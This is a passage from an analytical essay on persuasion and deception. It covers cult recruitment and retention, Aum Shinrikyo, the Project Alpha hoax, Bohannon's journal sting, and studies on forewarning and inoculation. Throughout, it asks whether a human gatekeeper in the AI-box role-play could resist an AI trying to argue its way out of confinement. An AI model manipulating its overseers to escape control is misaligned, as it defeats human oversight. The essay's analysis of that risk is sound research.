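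The church did ask for much more than Graham did, as Langone says, but the two audiences had reached different stages. The workshop guests Barker studied had agreed to spend at least a weekend listening to a religious group, whereas anyone could walk into a stadium for an evening, and many who did were already Christians and had no conversion to declare. Measured against everyone who visited a Unification centre, the church's rate after two years falls below 0.5 per cent, or half of Graham's. The members who remained had also spent two years in the group, so their loyalty cannot measure the effect of one workshop. The 8 per cent who joined for more than a week are a better measure of that effect, though they too may have attended several courses first.

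A fairer test would compare guests with equally interested people who applied for a workshop but by chance did not get a place. Without such a group, nobody can say how many of the 8 per cent would have joined this or a similar community anyway. Barker (1986) herself calls the scarcity of comparison groups the most serious weakness of research on new religions.

Part of the disagreement is about what "brainwashing" means. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* notes that sociologists use the term sometimes for a psychological condition and sometimes for an organisation's programme of isolation, confession and intense study. Barker's numbers are strong evidence against the claim that guests left a workshop unable to choose, but they don't show whether a group runs such a programme for its established members. *Brief Amicus Curiae* notes that even the captors in Korea, who could starve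 and threaten their prisoners, converted very few of them to communism. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* replies that newer groups use more sophisticated social and psychological techniques than the Soviet and Chinese programmes did, but that doesn't necessarily make the techniques more effective.

The testimony of former members is hard to use because it varies with how they left. Several surveys found that people removed by deprogrammers were far more likely to say they had been brainwashed than people who had left on their own. The brief suggests that deprogrammers taught them this explanation, which also relieved them of responsibility for joining. That is plausible, but families were probably most likely to hire deprogrammers for members who showed no sign of leaving, and those members may really have been under tighter control.

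The mix of groups in a survey also matters. In one influential survey of 426 former members, 44 per cent of the respondents had belonged to the Unification Church, and deprogrammers had removed 70 per cent from their groups. In Langone's later survey of 301 people from 101 groups, 5 per cent had belonged to the Church and deprogrammers had removed 13 per cent. Critics who relied on samples like the first could easily mistake one church's Californian methods for the way all such groups recruit.

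The dispute reached the courts in Molko and Leal's case. The American Psychological Association joined Barker and other scholars in a brief that called the theory of "coercive persuasion" unscientific. It later withdrew from the brief, so neither side can cite the association as an authority. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that Molko and Leal could take their fraud claim to a jury, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the church's appeal. Neither decision established that brainwashing had taken place.

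### Why some members stayed

In the 1990s, the American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed that the best way to study brainwashing is to look at exit costs, meaning everything a member would lose, or expects to lose, by leaving. His colleague Stephen Kent described brainwashing as a technique for keeping members rather than obtaining them. On this view, Barker's workshop figures are accurate, but they cover recruitment, while brainwashing concerns retention.

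A recruit can stay in a group because leaving has become harder, even if her preferences have not changed. Suppose she values life in the group at 40, on an arbitrary scale, and life outside at 60. On the second day, leaving involves only an awkward conversation and a bus fare. If that difficulty subtracts 5 from the value of life outside, she goes. If she somehow stays for three years, she may have a husband, friends and a home in the group, no savings and no recent work. The difficulty of leaving might now subtract 30, reducing the value of going to 30. That is less than the 40 she gets from staying, so she stays, although she still thinks life outside is better.

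Ordinary marriages and careers are also hard to leave, and nobody calls those brainwashing. Zablocki makes the stronger claim that intense control can change members until leaving becomes almost unthinkable. Belief can certainly make leaving harder. In *Living Divine Principle*, a study of British members in 1976 and 1977, Barker asks why people stayed in so demanding a life, and finds part of the answer in the church's theology. Someone who believes she is helping to restore God's kingdom on earth gives up that purpose, as well as her work, when she leaves.

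It is hard to measure how difficult a member would find leaving without relying on the fact that the member stayed. If that is the only evidence that leaving was unthinkable, the theory can explain any case afterward but can't predict who will stay.

The rates at which members left fit Zablocki's account, in which exit costs rise, but they also fit a mixture of people whose exit costs never changed. If 80 of Barker's guests joined, 50 remained after a year and 40 after two, then 38 per cent left in the first year and 20 per cent of the rest in the second. The same figures would result if half of the 80 had a 70 per cent chance of leaving in any year and the other half had a 5 per cent chance. After one year, 12 of the first half and 38 of the second would remain, which makes 50, and after two years the total would be about 40. Repeated clicks on phishing emails are ambiguous in the same way,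 since they fit both habit and lasting differences between people.

Stronger evidence against permanent control comes from children who grew up in the church. They stood to lose their parents, friends and worldview by leaving, yet Barker (2011) reports that a large majority of the first such generation have left. The prospect of these losses delays many departures but does not seem to prevent most of them.

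Courts in Japan, where the church has been much larger than in Britain, have examined both its recruitment and its members' donations. In 2001 a court in Sapporo found that members had broken the law by recruiting people without revealing which religion they represented. Later cases mostly concern donations. In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of an elderly woman who had given the church more than 100 million yen and then signed a promise never to ask for it back. Doctors diagnosed her with dementia some months later. The court declared the promise void and told the lower court to consider whether the church's requests had made it hard for her to decide freely.

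In March 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered the dissolution of the church as a religious corporation. The order would remove its legal status and tax advantages but would not forbid anyone to worship. The court found that unlawful requests for donations had harmed more than 1,500 people, who lost about 20.4 billion yen in total, and that the harm had continued after the church promised reforms in 2009. The church appealed.

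These findings support the view that a group can obtain far more from its existing members than from workshop guests. They cannot show how often members gave in, because the courts heard only from people who had paid and regretted it.

### Doctors and scientists in Aum Shinrikyo

Barker's guests had never promised not to join a church. Some members of the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had entered professions with explicit commitments not to harm people and broke those commitments, which makes the group a harder test.

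On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. One of the five, Ikuo Hayashi, was an experienced heart surgeon, and the other four had studied science or engineering. A chemist in the group had made the sarin. Hayashi knew that the bags he punctured contained sarin and that the order came from the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, whom he had followed for about six years.

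Hayashi moved from surgery to murder gradually. He began as an ordinary follower, gave up his hospital job in 1990 to live in the group, and worked as a doctor there. By the time of the attack, he had used anaesthetics to interrogate other members and electric shocks to erase their memories. Each of these acts broke a doctor's duties more seriously than the last and made the next a smaller change.

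The process could be much faster. Tomomasa Nakagawa, another doctor, joined in early 1988, shortly before he qualified, and became a full-time member in August 1989. About two months later, less than two years after joining, he helped to kill a lawyer who was acting against the group, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son.

Part of the explanation is that Aum gave the rule a new meaning. Asahara taught that killing someone at the right moment could save that person from bad karma and lead to a better rebirth. A doctor who believed this could see the killing as helping the victim. Barker argues in *In God's Name* that religious justifications can lead believers to do things they would otherwise never have considered. Aum's doctors knew who was asking, unlike the help-desk agents, but they had come to believe something false about what killing does.

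These cases are suggestive evidence for the self-prediction claim. In 1988 Hayashi, a heart surgeon, would surely have said, and meant, that nobody could persuade him to poison commuters. There is no record that anyone asked him, but by becoming a doctor he had made a commitment at least as public as a role-play gatekeeper's resolve, and he had kept it for years.

The Aum cases are weak evidence about how often such commitments fail. Aum had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, and prosecutors brought fewer than 200 of them to trial. Nobody knows how many doctors and scientists heard Asahara speak and walked away, or joined and left when he asked too much. He could also pick people for the worst tasks from those who had already done everything else he wanted. He could not have selected a guard this way if someone else had appointed the guard.

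The group also used force. In January 1994 Kotaro Ochida, a pharmacist who had worked at Aum's clinic, came back to rescue a patient. Members caught him, and Asahara had him killed. Hayashi and Nakagawa worked for a leader who could punish refusal with death, whereas the rules of the role-play forbid the person playing the AI to threaten the gatekeeper.

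## Project Alpha: magicians in a parapsychology laboratory

Scientists are gatekeepers too, because part of their job is to accept a claim only when the evidence meets a standard. In November 1979 two young magicians, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, began posing as psychics at a university laboratory in St Louis, Missouri. They were working with the magician James Randi, who wanted to show that parapsychologists were easy to deceive. He called the deception Project Alpha and revealed it at a press conference in January 1983.

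### Bent keys in St Louis

The McDonnell Laboratory for Psychical Research opened at Washington University in 1979 with $500,000 from James McDonnell, the chairman of an aircraft company. Its director, the physicist Peter Phillips, was interested in psychokinesis, the supposed power to move or bend objects by thought. The performer Uri Geller had made the idea famous by bending spoons on television. When the laboratory announced it was looking for psychics, Shaw, aged 18, and Edwards, aged 17, applied separately.

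A Washington Post article reproduced in the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983) describes some of their methods. In one test, staff stapled a picture inside an envelope and let Edwards take it into a quiet room to concentrate. He pulled out the staples, looked at the picture and put back all but one staple, which he had dropped in the dark and couldn't find. He asked to feel the envelope once more, announced what was in it and tore it open himself so that nobody would notice the missing staple. He said the laboratory recorded a success. When a test looked too difficult, the two complained of "bad vibrations" and asked to be excused.

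In another session, Phillips and three other people each held several keys in a closed fist, and one key in each hand turned out to be bent. Phillips's early report stated that Edwards had never been allowed to touch the keys. Edwards said that he had picked them up and bent them while people were looking elsewhere, so the report was wrong about the one detail that made the result remarkable.

Phillips said that at one point he was "80 percent sure" the powers were real. Bent keys could hardly justify that much confidence, because under loose controls a good trickster can bend a key as reliably as a real psychic could, so a bent key doesn't help tell them apart. An observer would have to start out thinking a psychic four times as likely as a trickster to end up 80 percent sure. One who started out thinking a trickster 20 times as likely would still put the chance of a real psychic below 5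 percent, however many keys had bent. Phillips told the newspaper that he had trusted his subjects completely, and that trust seems to explain most of his confidence.

Accounts differ on how long the deception lasted. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha* reports that the magicians fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments. The Post reports more than 120 hours. Four years is too long, because the press conference came little more than three years after the tests began, and by then the laboratory had changed its methods and stopped working with both men.

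### Randi's letters and the change of method

Randi sent the researchers he was deceiving 22 letters that described the kinds of trick the two magicians might use, offered his help and suggested ways of catching them. By his account, he advised Phillips to put only one object in front of a subject at a time, to mark it permanently, and never to let subjects change the procedure. In the early sessions, however, the table held many spoons and keys, identified by paper tags on loops of string, and a subject could take the tags off and swap them.

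Phillips took the advice in the summer of 1981, more than a year and a half after the tests began. According to *The Project Alpha Papers* (Storm and Phillips, 2015), a guide to an archive of articles about the hoax, he changed his mind after he asked Randi to assess a tape of the laboratory's sessions and Randi convinced him that the two might well be tricksters. At about the same time, Phillips heard a rumour that they were. It had come indirectly from Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist and amateur conjuror who had learned of the hoax that July. The parapsychologist who passed it on did not name a source, so the laboratory treated it as hearsay.

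That August, Phillips showed his tape at the annual convention of the Parapsychological Association, along with footage from Randi of how to bend metal by trickery. Truzzi, who was there, wrote in Zetetic Scholar in 1987 that several people asked how the two tapes differed, and that one prominent researcher said work like this was setting the field back many years. Phillips says he began by telling the audience that he was not claiming the tape showed real psychokinesis and that he wanted advice on how to do better. He had also added words such as "apparently" to the written report after talking to Randi. On 1 September the laboratory announced that it did not claim to have conclusive evidence of psychic ability.

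The effects disappeared under the stricter controls that followed. The laboratory reported two sets of negative results in 1982 and ended its work with Shaw and Edwards that July. It had never caught either of them cheating, but the controls protected it because they did not require anyone to work out who was honest.

What the controls prevented is less clear. Shaw and Edwards say they used no tricks in the later tests, so either they could find no way round the new rules or they did not try. Phillips's staff had also become suspicious by then, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of greater vigilance. Both changes followed from the warnings, but only after a demonstration and a rumour about Shaw and Edwards; a year and a half of letters had not brought them about. Experiments on forewarning can separate these influences better than the history of one laboratory can.

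### Objections to the hoax

Randi called Project Alpha "a legitimate, serious sociological experiment" and said he had not meant to embarrass anyone. Discover magazine, which organised his press conference, printed an editorial that dismissed most parapsychologists' experiments as poorly controlled and suggested that the American Association for the Advancement of Science expel the Parapsychological Association.

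Phillips objected that Randi and his supporters dwelt on the laboratory's early mistakes and left out its later work. He says he has a letter in which Randi denies any obligation to mention the experiments that were free of fraud. On 1 April 1982, while the hoax was still under way, Randi publicly gave Phillips a "Straight Spoon Award" for tightening his methods. Truzzi found that Randi did not mention the award when he announced the hoax nine months later.

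Truzzi also doubted that the convention supported Randi's conclusion about the field. Randi had sat next to him during Phillips's talk and said he was proud of the parapsychologists for being so sceptical. Project Alpha tested very few people, and they responded differently. Phillips believed at first and then corrected himself. Berthold Schwarz, a psychiatrist, wrote a monograph supporting Shaw's powers and had to withdraw it. John Hasted, a British physicist whom Randi particularly hoped to catch, was reportedly cautious because he had heard the rumours. These cases can't show how often researchers are fooled, because there are so few of them and Randi did not pick his targets at random. Truzzi thinks the laboratory's large grant led Randi to mistake it for a major operation.

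The ethical complaint is that Randi lied to people who had done nothing dishonest. The laboratory reportedly spent $10,000 on hosting and testing the two magicians. Schwarz said he had hoped Shaw could help his seriously ill daughter and that Shaw had encouraged them both, which Shaw denied. Truzzi thought a psychologist who had interfered in colleagues' research in this way might have faced expulsion from the profession's main American body. Randi also said at the press conference that a "Project Beta" was already in progress, and some researchers began to suspect one another. Truzzi heard that a British university had sent back most of a $5,000 gift because a researcher feared it was part of the plot.

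Randi argued that no gentler method would have worked. Parapsychologists had often challenged him to reproduce a psychic's results in their laboratories and under their conditions. But they would have watched a known magician far more closely than a supposed psychic, so the conditions could never have been the same. This is a fair point about the test, and it also implies that the researchers would have been harder to deceive if they had known they were testing magicians.

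Phillips seems to have been less bitter than many of his defenders. In 1983 he told the Post that lying to researchers raised ethical problems, but that he should have accepted Randi's help earlier. He said he felt "exhilarated" because the laboratory had reached the right conclusion before publishing a wrong one. He and Randi both said the hoax had been worthwhile.

### Why a physics degree did not help

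A physicist learns to guard against faulty instruments, stray influences and wishful thinking, which don't adapt to the experimenter's precautions. A magician adapts by working out where people will look and acting somewhere else. When the laboratory changed an experiment, Shaw and Edwards invented a new trick on the spot.

People had made the laboratory's mistake about the keys long before 1979. In the 1880s Richard Hodgson, a leading member of Britain's Society for Psychical Research, arranged séances at which S. J. Davey, an amateur conjuror, played the medium. Davey specialised in slate-writing, in which messages seem to appear by themselves on a blank slate. The sitters wrote down what they had seen, and Hodgson and Davey compared their reports with what Davey had done.

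The reports were often wrong in ways that hid the trick. According to Truzzi, witnesses described things that Davey had not done, or described what he had done in a way that ruled out his real method. Truzzi says that all of the invited researchers took the results for genuine, but he doesn't say how many researchers there were, so the séances are better evidence about the quality of testimony than about how often people are fooled. Suppose a witness writes that a slate never left the table, when Davey had it on his lap for half a minute. A reader who trusts the witness will conclude that no trick was possible, and will be more certain of this the more careful and honest the witness seems.

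Some sitters still insisted that the phenomena were real after Davey had explained that they were not. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, a convinced spiritualist, argued that the important question was whether Davey's methods could explain most of what professional mediums did. Hodgson replied in an 1893 letter, *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace*, that it was difficult to imagine a greater misunderstanding. He and Davey had been testing whether a sitter's account of a séance could be trusted, and if it could not, nobody needed to know how each medium had cheated.

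The physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff met the same difficulty when they tested Uri Geller at the Stanford Research Institute in California in the early 1970s. They reported in Nature in 1974 that Geller, shut in a shielded room, had drawn pictures closely resembling ones he could not see, but that they had not managed to observe him bending metal under adequate controls. Randi and other critics argued that Geller could have learned what was in the pictures, for example through a hole in the wall or from a companion. Targ and Puthoff replied that their precautions had ruled this out. Geller has never confessed, so the dispute depends on how far readers trust the description of the tests. By 1984 most parapsychologists no longer thought his powers genuine, according to the Skeptical Inquirer (1984), a magazine for sceptics that gave Randi much of the credit.

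The Stanford institute was still doing psychic research in 1983, by then for American military intelligence. Officials attached the Post article to a memo, now in the CIA file, on whether Project Alpha should worry them. The memo concludes that it should not, partly because a government monitor checked the procedures and partly because the psychics had long been associated with the staff and were "known to have extremely high ethical standards". The monitor was a control, but the second reason relied on the kind of trust that Phillips had placed in Shaw and Edwards.

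Knowing about deception helps more than knowing physics, but only with familiar kinds of deception. Dennis Stillings, who ran a small group in Minneapolis interested in psychic research, was angry about Project Alpha and hoaxed Randi in return. As Truzzi recounts, Stillings printed two copies of a false newsletter announcing a $217,000 grant for research on metal-bending, and posted them to Shaw and Edwards. Randi believed it, and in April 1983 he gave the grant one of his mocking annual awards. He gave the sum as $250,000 and named a real company as the donor, although the newsletter had named none. He later apologised to the company. One telephone call to the company would have exposed the hoax, just as one call exposed the false police officer in Kentucky.

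Randi's skill as a magician protected him against spoon-bending tricks but not against a forged newsletter. It helped the laboratory mainly after Phillips had turned it into rules that staff who weren't magicians could follow. In 1983 the sociologist Harry Collins went further, arguing that a magician need not attend every experiment if researchers first publish a strict procedure and challenge magicians to beat it. Such a challenge is a penetration test of the procedure, and unlike Project Alpha, it has the researchers' consent.

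### Whether anyone gave up a standard

The laboratory's staff were wrong about who Shaw and Edwards were and what they had done with the keys, which makes the staff more like the help-desk agents than like the gatekeeper in the AI-box role-play. There is no sign that anybody persuaded Phillips to lower his initial standard of evidence for psychic powers.

The warnings make this reading harder to accept. After Randi's first letter, Phillips could no longer say he had not thought of trickery. He knew of specific precautions, did not take most of them for over a year, and let a subject open a sealed envelope. Someone might reasonably call that giving up a standard at the subject's request.

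Phillips answered that he had chosen to start informally, giving the two some freedom to show what they could do, and had meant to impose controls later. The mathematical writer Martin Gardner thought this foolish and recommended suspecting every self-described psychic from the first day and using hidden cameras. Phillips replied that secretly filming people would have got him into trouble with the university committee that protects research subjects. Truzzi thought there was a substantial but not conclusive case that the early sessions really were informal.

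The events of 1981 support Phillips. He tightened the controls soon after he came to believe that trickery was a serious possibility, which suggests he had kept his standard all along but had badly misjudged how likely he was to need it. If Shaw and Edwards had talked him out of that standard, evidence that they might be cheating would have made little difference to him, because he would no longer have thought that controls mattered. The tax officials who doubted a caller and changed their passwords anyway had less excuse, because their rule applied whether they were suspicious or not.

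Even after the press conference, Schwarz and another enthusiast, Walter Uphoff, still believed that Shaw and Edwards had produced some real effects, because Randi had not explained every trick. Truzzi thought Schwarz and Uphoff were wrong but not irrational. Randi, like most magicians, preferred not to publish his methods, and most people accept a magician's word that he cheated because that is the simpler explanation.

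### A flawed paper and 304 journals

Project Alpha involved a handful of researchers. In 2013 the science journalist John Bohannon tried a deception on the editors of 304 open-access journals and counted the results. Such journals let anyone read their articles free, and those in this sample charged authors a fee to publish. Bohannon invented a biologist at an imaginary institute in Eritrea and sent the journals slightly different versions of a paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen fought cancer. Friedman, in an article for the New York Academy of Sciences, quotes Bohannon's view that anyone with more than "a high-school knowledge of chemistry" should have seen that the experiments were worthless.

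Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) gives the results. The rate depends on how one counts the journals that never decided.

| Outcome | Journals | Share of all 304 | Share of the 255 that decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 157 | 52% | 62% |
| Rejected | 98 | 32% | 38% |
| Still reviewing | 20 | 7% | – |
| Apparently abandoned | 29 | 10% | – |

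The Columbia Journalism Review reports 97 rejections, which makes no important difference. An abandoned journal cannot reject a paper, so 62 per cent is the better estimate of how often working journals in the sample accepted this one.

The overall acceptance rate depends heavily on the mix of journals sampled. Bohannon drew 167 of the journals from a directory meant to list respectable open-access titles, 121 from a librarian's list of publishers suspected of taking fees without checking papers, and 16 from both. Among the journals that reached a decision, 45 per cent of those in the directory and 82 per cent of those on the suspect list accepted the paper.

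The result could not show whether open access was to blame, though many readers took it as a verdict on open access. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) reports the objection that Bohannon had no control group of subscription journals, a limitation he acknowledged. If similar subscription journals had also accepted the paper 62 per cent of the time, the open-access business model would explain none of the failure, whereas if they had accepted it 10 per cent of the time, the model might explain most of it. Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open access publishing* notes that Science, which published Bohannon's article, conceded that some traditional journals might have fallen for the hoax too.

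There is still reason to expect a difference, because a journal that earns its income from authors loses money whenever it rejects a paper, while one that depends on subscribers has to keep its readers. *The Science Peer Review Sting*, a commentary on Bohannon's article, calls for a comparison with subscription journals of similar field, age and influence, but predicts that open-access journals would still have accepted the fake paper more often.

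Bohannon also found that 106 journals showed signs of having reviewed the paper, and about 70 per cent of these accepted it. That leaves roughly 83 acceptances among the 149 journals that showed no such signs, or 56 per cent. Review evidently gave little protection, and many of the reviews dealt only with layout and language. It did not necessarily make the decisions worse, though, since an editor can reject a bad paper at once without sending it to reviewers.

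Only 36 journals received comments that identified any of the scientific faults, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway. Their editors didn't know that the author was invented, but they had been told about the faults. Of all the people in these hoaxes, they come closest to knowingly approving something that failed the standard they were supposed to apply. Nobody had argued them into it, and the most likely explanation is that they cared more about the fee than the standard.

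Haider and Åström compare Bohannon's test with an earlier hoax by the physicist Alan Sokal. In 1996 the cultural-studies journal Social Text published an article in which Sokal argued, in fashionable language and with deliberate nonsense about physics, that physical reality is a social construct. He then revealed that it was a parody. The editors replied that they had thought the article a little odd and had asked him to cut much of it, which he refused to do. They doubted its quality but published it anyway because they took it for a physicist's sincere attempt to engage with their field, and they complained that he had abused their trust. Sokal later wrote that not much followed from one journal publishing one parody, especially as the journal did not use outside reviewers at the time.

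## Experiments on forewarning, inoculation and precommitment

Peter Phillips did not follow most of Randi's advice for a year and a half, so a warning does not help everyone. The gatekeeper in the AI-box role-play gets a more specific warning than he did, about one known person on one evening, and has also resolved to refuse. Most of the people who gave in to impostors and swindlers had neither advantage. Psychologists have tested how much each helps, though mostly in separate experiments.

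### What a warning does

Forewarning means telling people that someone will try to persuade or deceive them. If they know the subject, they can prepare arguments. Even if they know only that someone wants to change their minds, they have a motive to listen more critically.

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined 17 experiments in which everyone received a message against their own views, but only some people were warned first. On average, the warned people moved towards the message by 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) less than the others. If warned and unwarned people were paired at random, the warned person would have resisted more in about 61 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the warning made no difference.

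The average effect combines very different results for different topics. Six of the experiments compared a topic that would soon affect the participants with one that hardly affected them. For example, students might hear that their university would introduce a demanding final exam at once, or only in some years' time. Warnings had no effect when the topic hardly affected participants, but when it would soon affect them, the effect was 0.92 standard deviations, or about 74 pairs in 100.

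That second figure is probably too high. It is based on about 217 people, and two small experiments by the same researchers found effects of 2.3 and 2.7, far larger than any other experiment found. Without those two, the average is roughly 0.6, or 66 pairs in 100.

Warnings seem to work by making people think. In three experiments, researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no significant effect. When researchers instead asked people to write down their thoughts in that interval, resistance was stronger than usual. Warning people of the message's subject had about the same effect as warning them only that somebody intended to persuade them. This counts against the theory that people resist mainly because they resent an attempt to limit their freedom. If they did, a warning of persuasive intent should have produced the most resistance.

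A warning can also have the opposite effect for a while. In 20 experiments, researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the message arrived, and people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the view they were about to hear. Wood and Quinn think people did this to protect their self-image, because someone who already half agrees will not look gullible later. People moved most when they expected an expert, or when they heard that the message had persuaded earlier audiences. The shift almost disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message.

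A gatekeeper who has heard that the AI's player is brilliant and has already persuaded two people is in much the same position. People shifted toward the coming message when they did not care much about the subject, but moved away from it when they did. A gatekeeper who has publicly said that nothing could persuade them presumably cares about the outcome, so the player's reputation alone might make them more resistant before the conversation starts.

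The messages still had some effect after a warning. In seven experiments, people who received both the warning and the message were 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who received neither. This result is less secure than the others, because allowing for real differences between the studies widens the range of likely values to include zero.

These experiments differ from a guard's situation in ways that affect any estimate based on them. The warning came at most 15 minutes before the message, the message was short, and nobody answered the participants' objections. They measured opinions on a scale, which are easier to shift than a decision to break a rule.

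### People who think a warning is for others

In 2002 the psychologist Brad Sagarin and three colleagues published experiments on advertisements that used fake experts, such as an actor dressed as a professional. They taught students to distinguish these advertisements from ones with real experts, and afterwards the students found the ones with fake experts less persuasive. The effect carried over to new advertisements and lasted beyond the laboratory session.

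In the last experiment, Sagarin and his colleagues told some students that people like them were easy to fool. They had others rate a deceptive advertisement, then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had just been fooled. The warning had little effect, but the students who had seen their own mistake became clearly more resistant. The researchers concluded that people ignore lessons about manipulation while they think they are invulnerable.

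If Sagarin is right, gatekeepers who believe "nothing could persuade me" may prepare less well than people who have been fooled once. Simulated phishing also shows people their own mistakes, but it barely reduced later clicks in San Diego, perhaps because so few employees read the training page. The students in Sagarin's experiment, by contrast, had to look at their own answer to a question they had just considered.

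A field experiment by Susanne Scheibe and colleagues (2014) comes closer to real fraud, because its participants had all been fraud victims. Callers warned some of them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had once worked as a telemarketer rang with a mock offer. Some people were offered the scam they had heard about, and others a different one.

Both kinds of warning reduced the share of people who accepted the offer without reservation. People warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while those warned about a different one tended only to express doubts. That difference would matter with a patient swindler, who can keep talking to someone who doubts but has not refused. The warning about the same scam became somewhat less effective between two and four weeks, but the warning about a different scam did not.

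The general warning is more relevant to the takeover claim. Nobody can tell a gatekeeper which argument a mind far above human level would use, so the gatekeeper would have to rely on a defence against unknown arguments.

### Inoculation with weakened arguments

Inoculation gives people a weakened argument or trick, together with its refutation, so that they will resist the full version later. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis introduced it in 1961, comparing it with vaccination. They worked with beliefs that almost everyone held, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often, and expected them to be fragile because people had never had to defend them.

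Their experiment had two sessions. In the first, participants prepared to defend some of these beliefs, either with arguments in favour or with a few arguments against that the material then refuted. They did nothing to prepare for the others. They then rated how true each belief was, on a scale from 1 to 15. A few days later they read strong attacks on the beliefs and rated them again. Ratings fell least for beliefs where the preparation had included refuted objections.

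The original report left out much of the statistical detail, so nobody could tell how large the effect was. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Sixty Years Later* (2023) with 679 Dutch students and two beliefs, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the preparation. The table gives the average ratings.

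| Preparation | Before the attack | After the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Inoculation reduced the loss of belief by 37 per cent compared with no preparation. If one student were picked at random from each group, the inoculated student would have lost less belief than the unprepared one about 62 times in 100. Students who had read only supporting arguments started out the most convinced and lost the most belief. A guard who has been taught only good reasons for a rule may therefore feel very sure of it but be poorly prepared for an attack.

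The benefit was somewhat smaller than the falls in belief suggest. Reading objections seems to have lowered belief slightly before the attack, which accounts for about a quarter of the advantage over no preparation. Fransen and colleagues also excluded students who rated either belief below 10 after the preparation. If the objections pushed some doubters below 10, the inoculated group was left with a larger share of firm believers, although the three groups ended up similar in size. For the belief about antibiotics alone, inoculation did no better than no preparation.

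The attack typically moved students from "definitely true" (13 to 15 on the scale) to "probably true" (10 to 12), so few can have come to reject the belief. A gatekeeper could lose that much certainty and still refuse entry.

John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the available studies in 2010 and found that inoculation had an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no preparation, almost the same as in the replication. Its advantage over supporting arguments was half as large. Protection was as strong after a moderate delay as immediately after treatment, but it declined after about two weeks.

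They also found that refuting one set of arguments protected people just as well against different arguments. McGuire (1961) reasoned that people rely on the refutation they have read when they face the same arguments, but that it helps against new ones mainly by provoking them to look for support for their belief. If so, inoculation could help a guard who cannot know what the other side will say.

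The theory also gives a reason to distrust the assurance of someone who, like the objector in Yudkowsky's opening conversation, cannot imagine any argument that would persuade them. McGuire chose beliefs such as the value of brushing one's teeth because his participants could hardly imagine an argument against them, which made the beliefs easy to attack. A gatekeeper who has heard and answered the best arguments for opening the box has more reason to be confident than one who has never thought of any.

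### Better judgement or more suspicion

Most recent inoculation research uses short videos, texts or games to teach people to recognise misinformation. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, examines how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. Participants in such studies rate posts and headlines, but they don't have to refuse a person who keeps asking.

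Researchers disagree about whether the treatment improves judgement or merely makes people suspicious of everything. Suppose a clerk receives 100 genuine requests and 100 forged ones, and accepts 90 of the genuine and 40 of the forged. If the treatment improves judgement, the clerk might still accept 90 genuine requests but only 16 forged ones. If it only makes the clerk more suspicious, accepting just 16 forged requests would mean accepting only about 70 genuine ones. Counting only the accepted forgeries would not distinguish these outcomes.

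Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them generally more sceptical or more credulous. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal of an earlier re-analysis, which had covered only eight studies. Another analysis, which pooled individual data from 30 experiments, found no improvement in judgement and a greater readiness to call information false, so the question is still open.

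A help desk needs to get better at telling deceptive callers from honest ones, because nearly all its callers are honest and it exists to serve them. The AI-box gatekeeper could manage with indiscriminate suspicion, because only one party ever asks to be let out and the gatekeeper has promised to refuse every request. In a real project, such suspicion would have a drawback, since people presumably keep an AI in a box and talk to it to find out when it is right.

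How long the protection lasts seems to depend mainly on memory. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes tests of boosters, or reminders given after the original treatment, with texts, a game and videos. A booster aimed at memory preserved the full effect of the videos for 30 days. The results for texts and the game were in the same direction, but the advantage over people without a booster was not statistically significant.

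Inoculation can also work outside the laboratory. In 2025 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported showing a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to more than 375,000 Instagram users in Britain. In a quiz question afterwards, viewers were 21 percentage points better than a control group at recognising manipulation in a news post, and the researchers could still detect an effect five months later. But only about 800 people answered, and people who answer quizzes in advertisements may be more attentive than those who scroll past.

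All of this concerns beliefs and judgements, but a gatekeeper also has to keep a resolution. The closest test is *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), an experiment on people's New Year resolutions. Some participants read a message that prepared them for the temptations and excuses ahead, and others read nothing. The message made people feel that their resolution was under threat, which is supposed to be the first step towards resistance. But it did not strengthen their attitude to the resolution, their confidence or their intention to keep it.

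That is one negative result, and resolving to exercise is not much like promising to guard something. Still, the writing task meant to strengthen health students' resolve against a senior doctor had no clear effect either. So far, preparing people's arguments has worked better than trying to strengthen their resolve.

### Promises

People hold to a resolution more firmly when others know about it, or at least when there is a record of it. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked people to judge the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. Participants who wrote their own judgement on paper before hearing the others, signed or unsigned, went along with the group much less often than those who wrote nothing. Participants who wrote on a toy pad and wiped it clean before anyone else could see it gave in more often than those who used paper, but less often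 than those who wrote nothing.

Writing something down was therefore enough to make people stick to it, even without an audience. However, participants had made the commitment only moments earlier, and it concerned a fact they could see for themselves. The others in the group stated their answers but never argued.

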